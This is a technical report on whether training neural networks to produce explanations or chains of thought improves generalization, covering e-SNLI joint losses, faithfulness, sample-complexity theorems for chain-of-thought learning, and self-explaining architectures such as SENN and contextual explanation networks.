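# Training Neural Networks to Explain Themselves, and Whether It Improves Generalization

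## What it means to train a network to explain itself

A self-explaining network is a neural network that outputs an explanation together with its prediction, or that computes its prediction from the explanation. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, traces the idea to research on expert systems in the 1980s and gives trust as the reason for wanting it, since people trust each other's decisions partly because they can ask for reasons. Another hope is that a network trained to produce the reason for an answer, as well as the answer, will learn a better method for getting answers, one that still works on cases unlike those in its training data.

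### Loss, generalization and shortcuts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, researchers collect examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, and choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For classification, the usual loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training algorithm computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. Training on only inputs and final answers, without intermediate steps, is called end-to-end supervision.

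Much of the work on explanations uses a task called natural language inference. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, paid crowdworkers to write explanations for the roughly 570,000 pairs in the existing Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). One pair, labeled a contradiction, has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed".

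A trained network is useful only if it generalizes, meaning it gives correct answers on examples outside its training set. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) formally defines an easy and a hard version of this. Training examples come from some probability distribution P_in over inputs and labels. In-distribution generalization, the easy version, is performance on new examples from P_in. Out-of-distribution generalization, the hard version, is performance on examples from a different distribution P_out, which differ in kind from the training examples. A related quantity, sample complexity, is the number of training examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy.

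A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on new data similar to its training data but fail on data that differs from it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the toy example of a network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the two shapes tend to appear in different places, and the moons are smaller. The network can therefore solve the task by recognizing shape, counting white pixels, or checking location, and testing it on similar pictures can't show which rule it learned. A standard network trained on this data learned the location rule, which fails when the shapes appear in other places.

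Natural language inference has shortcuts too. In SNLI, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises, so a network can often get the label right without using the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small language model reached 89.4% accuracy when trained on both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. Always guessing one label would give 33.3%. If "empty-handed" were common in contradictions, a network could label the stick pair correctly without using the information about the stick.

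### What counts as an explanation

Machine learning has no agreed definition of "explanation". *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) provisionally defines it as whatever a person would write when asked why data point x has label y. For the stick pair, a crowdworker wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A text like this, or a set of marked input words that serves the same purpose, is called a rationale.

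This rationale explains why the pair *is* a contradiction. It does not explain why a particular network *outputs* "contradiction", which the network may do for reasons unrelated to sticks. Human-written rationales always explain why a label is correct, since the crowdworkers wrote them without seeing any network's output.

Camburu and colleagues had some reason to think that rationales would discourage shortcuts. They trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to give labels and the other to give explanations. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second got only about 7 explanations right. A shortcut that works for predicting labels therefore mostly fails to produce correct explanations, so a loss that also covers explanations should penalize it.

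### Four ways to arrange the output

A network can handle the stick pair in several ways. In each of these the input is the premise and the hypothesis.

| Set-up | Output |
|---|---|
| Label only | "contradiction" |
| Predict-then-explain | "contradiction", followed by the sentence about the stick |
| Explain-then-predict | the sentence about the stick, followed by "contradiction" |
| Separate explanation head | "contradiction" from one output branch, the sentence about the stick from another |

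*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the two orderings as probabilities, where x is the input, y is the answer and z is the explanation. Predict-then-explain draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). Explain-then-predict draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z). Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, is a form of explain-then-predict. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) calls explain-then-predict "reasoning" and predict-then-explain "rationalization".

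In Sun's formula for explain-then-predict, the answer depends on both the explanation and the original input, so the network can compute the answer from the input without using the explanation. Camburu and colleagues prevented this by using one network to write an explanation from the sentence pair and a separate network to compute the label from the explanation alone. This works on their data because the wording of an explanation usually reveals the label, but it would not work everywhere. For example, "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and it explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

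In predict-then-explain training, the label that precedes the explanation is normally the correct one from the dataset. In use, it is the network's own prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the network has to justify a wrong label, which it was not trained to do. *Reason2Decide* (2025) reduces this mismatch by gradually replacing correct labels with predicted ones during training, with the replacement rate capped at 0.9 to keep errors from compounding.

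A separate explanation head is an output branch attached to a body that it shares with the label classifier. In the e-SNLI model, the shared body turns the premise into a list of numbers u and the hypothesis into a list v, then represents the pair as one longer list made of u, v, their differences and their products. A small classifier computes the label from this list, and a text generator computes the explanation from it. The generator also receives the label as its first word, so the model both has a separate head and is predict-then-explain. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, treat the two choices as independent and build all four combinations of whether the explanation depends on a label and whether it is an extra output of the network or an input to a second one.

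### The joint loss

To train both heads together, Camburu and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

L = a·L_label + (1−a)·L_explanation

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. L_label is −log p(contradiction | x) for the stick pair. L_explanation, the explanation objective, sums the same kind of term over the eleven words of the human-written rationale, starting with −log of the probability of "Holds", then −log of the probability of "a" given "Holds". Setting the weight a to 1 gives label-only training.

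The weight matters because the explanation term is a sum over many words and so tends to be much larger than the label term. Camburu and colleagues tried values of a from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the best label accuracy on held-out data at 0.6; Hase and colleagues, with a different network, settled on 0.5. The same imbalance arises when a language model writes the label and rationale as text and the loss is averaged over all words. If the label is one word and the rationale is eleven, the label contributes a twelfth of the average. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, point out that long rationales can swamp the label in this way, so they average the two losses separately and then add them.

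How could practice at explaining alter the label? Call the parameters of the shared body θ. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each training step changes θ by an amount proportional to

a·∇L_label + (1−a)·∇L_explanation

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. Suppose the network already gives "contradiction" a probability near 1 for the stick pair, thanks to some telltale word in the hypothesis. Then the first term is close to zero, and under label-only training this pair has nothing more to teach. The second term is still large. The generator cannot give high probability to "stick" and "hands" unless the shared representation carries information about what the adult in the premise is holding, so the gradient keeps pushing θ to encode it. The classifier computes its label from that same representation and now has the information available.

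The network doesn't need to produce explanations at test time. Developers can delete the explanation head after training, and θ keeps the values that the explanation loss helped to set. Explanation is then an auxiliary objective, an extra task used to shape a network's representation during training and not needed when the network is in use.

The argument shows only that the label *can* change. The joint loss doesn't require the classifier to use the new information. The representation may encode both the telltale word and the stick, with the classifier using the word and the generator using the stick. Elton raises this objection against two networks that diagnose lung nodules from scans. Both output a diagnosis along with scores for visual attributes such as texture and sphericity, and their developers say that the scores explain the diagnosis because the two branches share a base. Elton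 replies that a shared base is no evidence of a connection between the outputs, and proposes measuring how strongly each branch depends on the same internal activations. Hase and Bansal reviewed the first studies that used human-written explanations as an additional output, including e-SNLI, and found no gain in task performance. They thought it surprising that a network could learn to write coherent explanations with so little effect on the rest of what it learned.

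### Target, input or prior

Explanations can also enter training by other doors. Hase and Bansal sort the possibilities with a formula from Bayesian statistics. Given inputs X and labels Y, the probability of a set of parameters θ is

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ)·p(θ)

and an explanation can take the place of any of the three ingredients on the right-hand side: Y, X or p(θ).

As a *target*, the explanation joins Y, as something the network must output. The joint loss does this.

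When the explanation is used as an *input*, it becomes part of X, so the network receives the sentence about the stick along with the pair and has to produce the label. The danger is that the explanation can leak the label. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI do this, so a network that receives them at test time is in effect given the answer, and the work of human labellers is mistaken for an improvement in the model. Researchers who want explanations as inputs therefore have the network generate its own, or retrieve explanations that people wrote for other examples.

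An explanation used as a *prior* changes p(θ), the preference over parameters before the labels come in. For example, a developer might penalize any network whose label for the stick pair depends on words the crowdworker didn't highlight. The network neither produces nor receives the text, but someone has to decide how to translate a sentence into a preference over parameters. Hase and Bansal call this step an interpretation function.

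The roles can overlap. Hase and Bansal describe a student model that fits a straight line y = θx to noisy data. A teacher who wants a particular slope can either add one data point with a well-chosen label or change the student's prior over θ, and the student ends up with the same line. Explain-then-predict uses two roles in sequence, since the explanation is a target for the part of the network that writes it and an input for the part that answers.

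The explanations can come from people or from another model. In distillation, developers train a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, and these outputs can include rationales. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trained the student to produce the label and the rationale as two separate tasks.

### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Writers on this subject use "post-hoc" for two things that have little in common.

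Post-hoc methods explain a model that has already been trained. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) contrasts them with self-explaining networks. LIME, a well-known post-hoc method, would blank out different combinations of words in the stick pair, record how the network's output changes, and fit a simple linear formula to the results. A large weight on "empty-handed" and none on "stick" would suggest that the network is using a shortcut. Post-hoc methods leave the network's parameters unchanged, so their explanations cannot improve generalization unless somebody acts on them, for instance by repairing the dataset.

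The other is post-hoc rationalization, a justification that the network composes after its answer is fixed. *Rationalization* (2017), an early work on agents that comment on their own actions, adopted this as its aim. Its system generates the explanation a human would most likely give in the agent's place, whether or not it matches the process that led to the action.

At test time, a rationalization written after the label cannot change that label, but training on rationalizations can change how the network labels later examples. When a language model learns to write a label such as "contradiction" and then an explanation, the loss on the explanation is backpropagated through every earlier computation on which its words depend. These computations include the processing of the premise and hypothesis that also produces the label. Training on the explanation therefore changes the parameters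 the network uses to label similar pairs. In experiments so far, whether this change helps depends on the task and on how the label and rationale losses are combined.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. For a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending, the worst explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the judge believes it even though it misrepresents how the program reached its prediction.

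The crowdworker's sentence about the stick is plausible, and its reasoning about the two sentences is correct. But it is unfaithful if a network outputs it after picking the label from the word "empty-handed". A counterfactual test can expose this by changing the premise to "An adult dressed in black is outdoors". The correct label then becomes neutral, because the new premise leaves open whether the adult is walking away or holding anything. A network that still outputs "contradiction" was not relying on the stick. An ablation instead tests the training procedure. Researchers remove or scramble one part of it, such as the content of the rationales, and check whether the benefit remains.

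The joint loss rewards explanations for resembling the ones people wrote, and this resemblance is a form of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore say that a text generator trained on human explanations is not guaranteed to be faithful. They add that faithfulness must also be checked in models that are supposed to be interpretable by design. They prefer to measure it by degree rather than treat it as a yes-or-no property.

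Having a model write its explanation before its answer does not guarantee that the answer depends on the explanation. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often read a language model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. This was much less reliable on logic problems, where the models needed the reasoning to do well. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers do help an observer predict how the models will behave on related inputs.

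The order of the output, the effect on learning and the faithfulness of the text are therefore separate questions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. A network might faithfully state in its explanation that it chose "contradiction" because hypotheses containing "empty-handed" usually are contradictions. It would then fail on a dataset where they are not. Another network might write its sentence about the stick after the label, as a stock justification that misreports how it chose, and still label new pairs more accurately because learning to write such sentences had improved its representation of the premise.

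## Proofs that intermediate steps make learning easier

The case for training on reasons is easiest to prove when the reasons are a chain of thought that records each step of the computation that produces the answer. For this kind of reason, there are theorems on how many training examples and how much computation a learner saves by seeing the steps. The two savings can differ enormously, as a small puzzle shows.

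### Parity with ten hidden bits

Each input is a string of 100 random bits. The label depends on only ten of the positions, and the learner isn't told which. It is the parity of those ten bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

There are about 1.7×10^13 ways to choose ten positions from 100. A learner that tests these sets one by one may have to try trillions of them, because a nearly correct set looks no better than a wrong one. Even a set with nine correct positions and one wrong one predicts the label correctly on only half of all inputs, the same as random guessing.

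Now suppose every training example also includes the running parities: the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on up to all ten. The running parity changes exactly when the newly added bit is 1, so comparing each running parity with the one before it gives the value of the new bit. At each of the ten steps, the learner checks at most 100 input positions to find the one that matches this value in every example, so it needs at most 1,000 checks instead of 17 trillion.

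The saving in examples is much smaller. A wrong set has a one-in-two chance of fitting each new label, so after 60 labelled examples the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is about 0.00002. With running parities, about 20 examples are enough. The labels alone are enough to identify the right set, but finding it by brute-force search takes far too long.

Gaussian elimination does extract it. Each position gets an unknown that equals 1 if the position is in the hidden set and 0 if it isn't. Each labelled example is then a linear equation in 100 unknowns, with arithmetic modulo 2, and elimination solves the system once there are slightly more than 100 equations. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, acknowledge this, and their hardness theorem covers only learners that adjust a model using slightly inaccurate gradients of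 its average loss. If the hidden set is a fixed fraction of the input and the errors in the gradients are the worst possible, no such learner can do noticeably better than guessing after any polynomial number of gradient steps. This is because the labels for two different hidden sets are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the choice of hidden set has an exponentially small effect on the average gradient, and tiny errors hide it. Kim and Suzuki note that stochastic gradient descent, which works from individual examples, can in principle solve parity in polynomial time, so the theorem doesn't rule out every kind of neural network training.

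*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers running parities in which each step has a small chance of flipping and every later step inherits the error. With a 5% chance per step, the tenth running parity, which is the label, is wrong about 33% of the time. The equations then contradict one another, so Gaussian elimination fails, and the best known algorithm for noisy parity takes nearly exponential time when the hidden set is a fixed fraction of the input. Learning is far easier when the learner sees the chain, because the change between neighbouring steps still equals the hidden bit 95% of the time. The learner can find that bit's position by counting how often each input bit agrees with the change.

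### From hard to easy for a transformer

Kim and Suzuki also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn the task in a single gradient update if the loss covers every intermediate step and training supplies the correct earlier steps as input to the later ones. The steps combine the hidden bits in pairs. With eight hidden bits, they give the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight. Some of the solution is built into the model, which has one layer, attention that depends only on position, and a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity. The theorem shows that intermediate steps can make an intractable problem trivial for a gradient method, but it doesn't guarantee the same for ordinary language models.

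*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies the parity of all the input bits rather than of a hidden subset. It derives a favourable learning bound with a chain of thought and a much weaker one without. This comparison is less conclusive than Kim and Suzuki's, because a weak upper bound doesn't prove that the task is hard without a chain of thought.

In both of these results, the model writes out its steps when it is used. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn parity from written steps and then answer in one pass without writing any, which is what a developer needs if explanation is only an auxiliary objective. Training starts with the full chain. The next stage replaces the parities of pairs with zeros, the one after that does the same for groups of four, and so on until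 only the final answer is left to predict. Each stage trains one more layer to compute the parities that are no longer written out. For k hidden bits, this takes log₂ k stages and a number of examples polynomial in the input length. Here too the architecture is tailored to the problem, with limits on which positions each layer can attend to and gates that keep the layers' contents apart.

### Counting examples in general

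Parity is a single problem, but *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a framework for any task that a learner could solve by repeating one step. A next-token generator f takes a string and outputs one token. Starting from a prompt x, f runs T times, and each output token is appended to the string before the next run. The last token is the answer, and the T−1 generated tokens before it are the reasoning. The same f acts at every step, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token. During training, the learner sees x and either the last token alone (end-to-end supervision) or all T tokens (chain-of-thought supervision). In both cases, it is tested on predicting the last token for a new prompt.

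The standard for success comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner knows a class F of candidate generators that includes the true one. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training examples, it must output a predictor whose error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most ε. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to guarantee this for every distribution and every possible true generator in F.

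That number depends on how flexible the class is, and the usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. Take the functions that label a number 1 if it is at least some threshold c. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label a small number 1 and a larger one 0, so this class has d = 1. For yes/no labels, classical theory puts the sample complexity at a constant times

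(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

so halving the permitted error doubles the number of examples.

Applying a simple generator repeatedly can produce a very flexible function. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives an example in which each generator has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the generator outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. The class of all such generators has VC dimension 1. Suppose the prompts are one zero, two zeros, and so on up to T zeros, and the hidden sequence starts with T zeros. After T steps, the answers to these prompts are bits T+1 to 2T of the sequence, which can be anything. Knowing the answer to one prompt doesn't help predict another, so an end-to-end learner, which sees only final answers, needs a separate example for each prompt. The chain that starts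 from the longest prompt contains all of these bits, so one example with its chain can replace T examples without chains.

Joshi and colleagues had already proved that the end-to-end requirement never grows faster than d·T and that it reaches that rate for some classes. Hanneke and colleagues showed that many slower rates are also possible. For every growth rate r(T) that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁+T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), they construct a class whose end-to-end VC dimension is between r(T) and 2r(T). The construction restricts where 1s can appear in the hidden sequence. For example, if they can appear only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, counted from a movable starting point, the requirement grows like √T. Training on the intermediate steps therefore reduces the requirement greatly for some classes and only a little for others, including those where the end-to-end requirement does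 not grow with T.

With the chain revealed, Joshi and colleagues had a bound proportional to d·log T, and it was an open question whether the log T was necessary. Hanneke and colleagues removed it. For every class of finite VC dimension there is a constant c, which depends on the class but not on T, such that

(c/ε)·(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

examples are enough. A chain of T tokens unpacks into T ordinary examples for f: the prompt with the first token as its label, the prompt and first token with the second token as their label, and so on. Hanneke and colleagues show that a small number of well-chosen chains then determines a majority vote of generators that reproduces all the others in the training set. The drawback is the size of c, roughly d times a second quantity, the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than d.

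Two later papers removed that factor as well. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved that for binary tokens, the number of examples given by the classical rate, with the d of the single-step class, is enough to learn the whole chain, even if one wrong token makes the chain count as wrong. Learning to write a thousand correct steps therefore takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning to write one. Li's learner is far too slow to run, since it must build an enormous graph for each new prompt. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate with a simple method that trains several generators on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. The vote helps because the generators err at different steps, so most of them are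 right at any one step. For a chain of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, 18 generators suffice.

| Result | What training reveals | Growth of the number of examples (binary tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi, Vardi and colleagues | Final token | d·T in the worst case |
| Joshi, Vardi and colleagues | Whole chain | d·log T |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Whole chain | d times the dual VC dimension, for any T |
| Li; Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser | Whole chain | d, for any T |

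These are counts of examples, not measures of computing time. Joshi and colleagues show that if a learner can quickly find a generator that fits a given set of single steps, it can also learn quickly from chains of such steps. Even then, learning from final answers alone may be intractable.

### How much one chain is worth

The bounds so far depend on the flexibility of the class and ignore what the chain actually contains. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the content. In their model each hypothesis h maps an input to both an answer and a chain. For a candidate h and the true h*, they define

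I(h*, h) = −log P[h and h* give the same answer and the same chain]

where the probability is over inputs. This is large when a random example is likely to expose the difference between the two. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among all candidates whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It describes the bad candidate that is hardest to catch.

The sample complexity follows in a few lines. A bad candidate matches one random example, answer and chain together, with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), so it matches m independent examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). If the class contains |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| times this. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for m gives

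m = (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

For infinite classes, a version of the VC dimension, d, replaces log|H|. The rate is then d/I(ε) up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/ε without chains.

Suppose there are a million candidates, and any candidate that gets more than 1% of answers wrong also produces a different chain on at least half of all inputs. Then I(0.01) is at least log 2, or about 0.69. With δ = 0.01, about 27 examples with chains are enough, while the bound for answers alone is about 1,840.

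I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so chains can't increase the number of examples this bound requires, as long as the true hypothesis is in the class. They don't reduce it if the class allows any chain function to be paired with any answer function, because the chain then gives no information about the answer. At the other extreme, one example would be enough if the chain contained the entire function.

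Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on two classes small enough to enumerate. In one, the target is a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol, moves between a few internal states and then accepts or rejects the string. The chain is the list of states it visits. For strings of length 10, the ratio of I(ε) to ε predicted that learning the target exactly would take about 600 times fewer examples with chains, and the measured gain was between 100 and 1,000 times. Most of the information came early in the chain, so revealing the later states added little. In the other class, the target produces 16 new bits one at a time, each depending on a weighted sum of the previous eight. The predicted gain was about sixfold and the measured gain about fivefold. In both simulations, the learner picked at random among all hypotheses that fit the data. The agreement therefore supports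 the mathematics, but it is weak evidence about how a neural network trained by gradient descent would choose.

### When the generator is random

The results above assume a deterministic generator, but language models usually sample each word from a probability distribution. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) reworks the theory for that case. The learner must estimate the probability that the final token is 1, and its error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. Each step of a chain now gives the learner only one random draw from that step's distribution, rather than the exact correct output that a deterministic generator would give.

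Doron-Arad and colleagues construct classes in which, at equal accuracy, learning the final probability from chains takes arbitrarily many times more examples than learning one step, and learning it from final tokens takes arbitrarily many times more again. They tailored these worst cases to the chosen accuracy. For every class, though, the number of chains needed for error ε is at most the number of single-step examples needed for error ε/T, where T is the number of steps in the chain. This bound therefore requires learning each step more accurately as the chain gets longer.

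Chains also help in a more natural class, where the probability of the next bit is a logistic function of the last d bits. For chains of d² steps, learning takes on the order of d/ε examples from full chains and d²/ε from final tokens alone, ignoring logarithmic factors. An efficient algorithm can learn this class from full chains, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from final tokens if noisy parity is as hard as cryptographers believe.

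### Where the proofs stop

The most important condition in these theorems is that the chain of reasoning comes from the process being learned. In Joshi and colleagues' framework, one generator produces every token of the reasoning and then the answer, so a learner that can generate the steps can also generate the answer.

Chains of reasoning can be correct and still fail to meet this condition. Joshi, Magen and colleagues study chains from two "thinkers" who always reach the same correct answer by different steps, with each thinker supplying the chains for a different part of the inputs. Given standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to answer noticeably better than chance in the worst case, even if every chain is labeled with its thinker. The learner can train one model per thinker, but each model is reliable only on its own thinker's inputs, and the learner cannot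 tell which one to trust on a new input. Learning from mixed chains is still possible in some cases. In the parity puzzle, there are about 3.6 million orders in which to add the ten hidden bits, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds the bits even when the order varies from example to example. It adds up the changes along each chain, which makes the order irrelevant. The varying order still requires more data, since the number of examples now grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits. A collection such as e-SNLI has no single generator, because many crowdworkers wrote it in their own ways, and these results leave open which of the two cases it resembles.

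Explanations written after the fact fail the condition more directly. In the framework, f computes the answer from the tokens before it, whereas a rationalization comes after the answer. The CoT information measure doesn't depend on order, so the sentence about the stick would count as a "chain" for the label "contradiction". But any gain then requires that models with wrong labels also tend to produce wrong explanations, and Elton's objection to shared networks was that the two outputs need not be connected. If a network can combine any labelling rule with any way of writing explanations, the theory predicts no statistical benefit, which would fit the null results that Hase and Bansal found with human explanations. The theory also can't explain why scrambled rationales can still help, because its gains come from the steps' content.

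Human reasons are also noisy and incomplete. The guarantee that chains never hurt assumes that some hypothesis in the class reproduces both the answers and the chains perfectly. Altabaa and colleagues show that chains can hurt without that assumption. Suppose one hypothesis gets every answer right, but no hypothesis reproduces any of the chains. Every hypothesis then has the same error on answer and chain combined, so a learner that minimizes this error has no basis for choosing the correct one, while a learner that ignored the chains would find it. For annotators who make mistakes, the same paper gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed, which rises with noise, but it doesn't show that a realistic set of human explanations will help. Joshi, Magen and colleagues list chains with missing steps, which are common in human explanations, as an open problem.

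Finally, PAC guarantees apply only to new examples from the training distribution, which is the easier kind of generalization. A learner with a 1% error rate on that distribution could have a 100% error rate on another one made up entirely of the inputs it gets wrong. Altabaa and colleagues define a separate version of CoT information for the case where training and test distributions differ. Chains can help in this case if they identify the method exactly, which depends on the training inputs. Suppose position 3 of the parity puzzle is hidden and position 7 is not, but the two bits are equal in every training example. The running parities are then the same whichever of the two positions the learner picks. If it picks position 7, it will make no errors until the two bits vary independently, and then it will be wrong half the time.

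## Experiments with classifiers that have explanations built in

The theorems assume a chain of steps that actually produces the answer. A classifier partly meets this condition by design if its last stage computes the label only from the explanation. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers built several such networks and trained others to give better explanations, mostly for small images, survey data and film reviews. At this scale, experimenters can plant a shortcut in the training data, so they know which reason is wrong, and they can train each network several times to separate an effect from chance. But the "explanation" is usually a few numbers or a map of important pixels, which is very different from the crowdworker's sentence about the stick.

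### A linear model whose coefficients change

Linear regression is easy to interpret because each input has a fixed coefficient and the prediction is the sum of coefficient times input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep this form but let a network choose new coefficients for every input:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

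The term self-explaining neural network, or SENN, has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this report. A *concept encoder* h turns the input x into k numbers, each measuring how strongly a concept is present. A second network, θ, gives each concept a *relevance score*. An *aggregator* then combines the products of the concept values and their scores, usually by adding them up. The explanation is the list of concept values and their relevance scores.

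Suppose a SENN scores a handwritten digit for the class "7" using two concepts. A diagonal stroke is present to degree 0.9 and has relevance 2.0, and a curved base is present to degree 0.2 and has relevance −1.5. The score is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. According to the explanation, the stroke counts strongly in favour of "7" and the base counts slightly against it.

If the stroke is made clearer, so that its value rises from 0.9 to 1.0, the explanation implies that the score should rise to 1.7. But θ is itself a deep network, and it may give the stroke a relevance of only 1.5 in the altered image, which would lower the score to 1.2. The original explanation would then have been misleading about how the stroke affects the score, even though it added up correctly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without some restriction on θ, their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

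Their restriction is a stability penalty:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the rate at which the output changes with each input value, and Jₕ(x) is the table of rates at which each concept changes with each input value. The second term is the rate at which the output would change if the relevance scores stayed fixed. In the example, the output would rise by 2 per unit of stroke if the scores were fixed, but it actually falls by 3, a gap of 5. Training on the penalty shrinks such gaps, so that the network behaves like a linear model near each input.

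The network also has to invent its concepts. To stop the encoder from discarding too much of the input, a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the concept values alone, and a reconstruction loss L_h measures how far the rebuilt version is from the original. The full training loss is

L = L_label + λ·L_θ + ξ·L_h

where λ and ξ set the weight of the two extra terms. A further pressure towards sparsity keeps most concepts inactive on any one input. To find out what a concept means, a person looks at the training images that activate it most.

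No term in this loss refers to a human explanation. The stability penalty measures whether a network's reasons are consistent, not whether they are good, so a SENN that recognized moons by their location could satisfy it perfectly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted accuracy "on par" with ordinary networks as a precondition for claiming better explanations, and they got it, but they were not trying to improve generalization. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their architecture reached 99.11% test accuracy with no stability penalty, 99.03% with the penalty they used for their illustrations, and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a SENN scored 78.56%, which they describe as typical for a regularized network of that size. A SENN beat logistic regression at predicting criminal risk scores, by 82.02% to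 78.54%, but logistic regression is a much weaker baseline than an ordinary neural network.

The researchers were surprised to find that a moderate stability penalty raised accuracy on some datasets. They attributed this to regularization, which is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Regularizers often help on new data whatever their stated purpose, so almost every positive result with built-in explanations could be due to regularization rather than to the explanations themselves.

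Follow-up work has kept the goal of matching the performance of ordinary networks. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) used a SENN to decide which base stations a phone should connect to in a simulated network. The SENN's mean score over 15 runs was 1.805, against 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best hand-written rule. The ordinary network had the higher median, 1.890 to 1.807, and the SENN's scores fell as the stability penalty grew. The paper also mentions Q-SENN, a 2024 variant that allows only coarse, sparse links between concepts and classes and that improved both accuracy and readability on harder image tasks.

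### Explanations that are small models

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) makes a stronger claim, that predicting by way of an explanation helps a network learn. A deep network reads one part of the input, the *context*, such as a satellite photograph, and outputs the coefficients of a linear model. That linear model is the explanation, and the system applies it to the other part of the input, a set of readable *attributes* such as answers to a household survey, to get the prediction. The deep network can only produce coefficients by mixing linear models from a small dictionary, which it learns during training.

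In one experiment, the network classified groups of households in Uganda as poor or non-poor, using satellite images and 65 survey variables. It ended up relying on two linear models, one mainly for urban areas and the other for rural ones, which gave different weights to variables such as the reliability of the water supply. It classified 81.5% of test cases correctly, against 77.4% for an ordinary network that received both kinds of data and 75.7% for a single linear model on the survey answers. There were only 142 test cases, so it classified about six more correctly than the ordinary network did.

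The improvement looks larger on film reviews, but most of it reflects a weak baseline. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018), a short companion paper by Al-Shedivat and colleagues, reports an error rate of 6.9% at telling good reviews from bad, against 13.2% for the same kind of text network without explanations. A footnote gives 8.1% as the best earlier figure for a similar network trained on the same labels. On the two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, contextual explanation networks and ordinary ones had error rates within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

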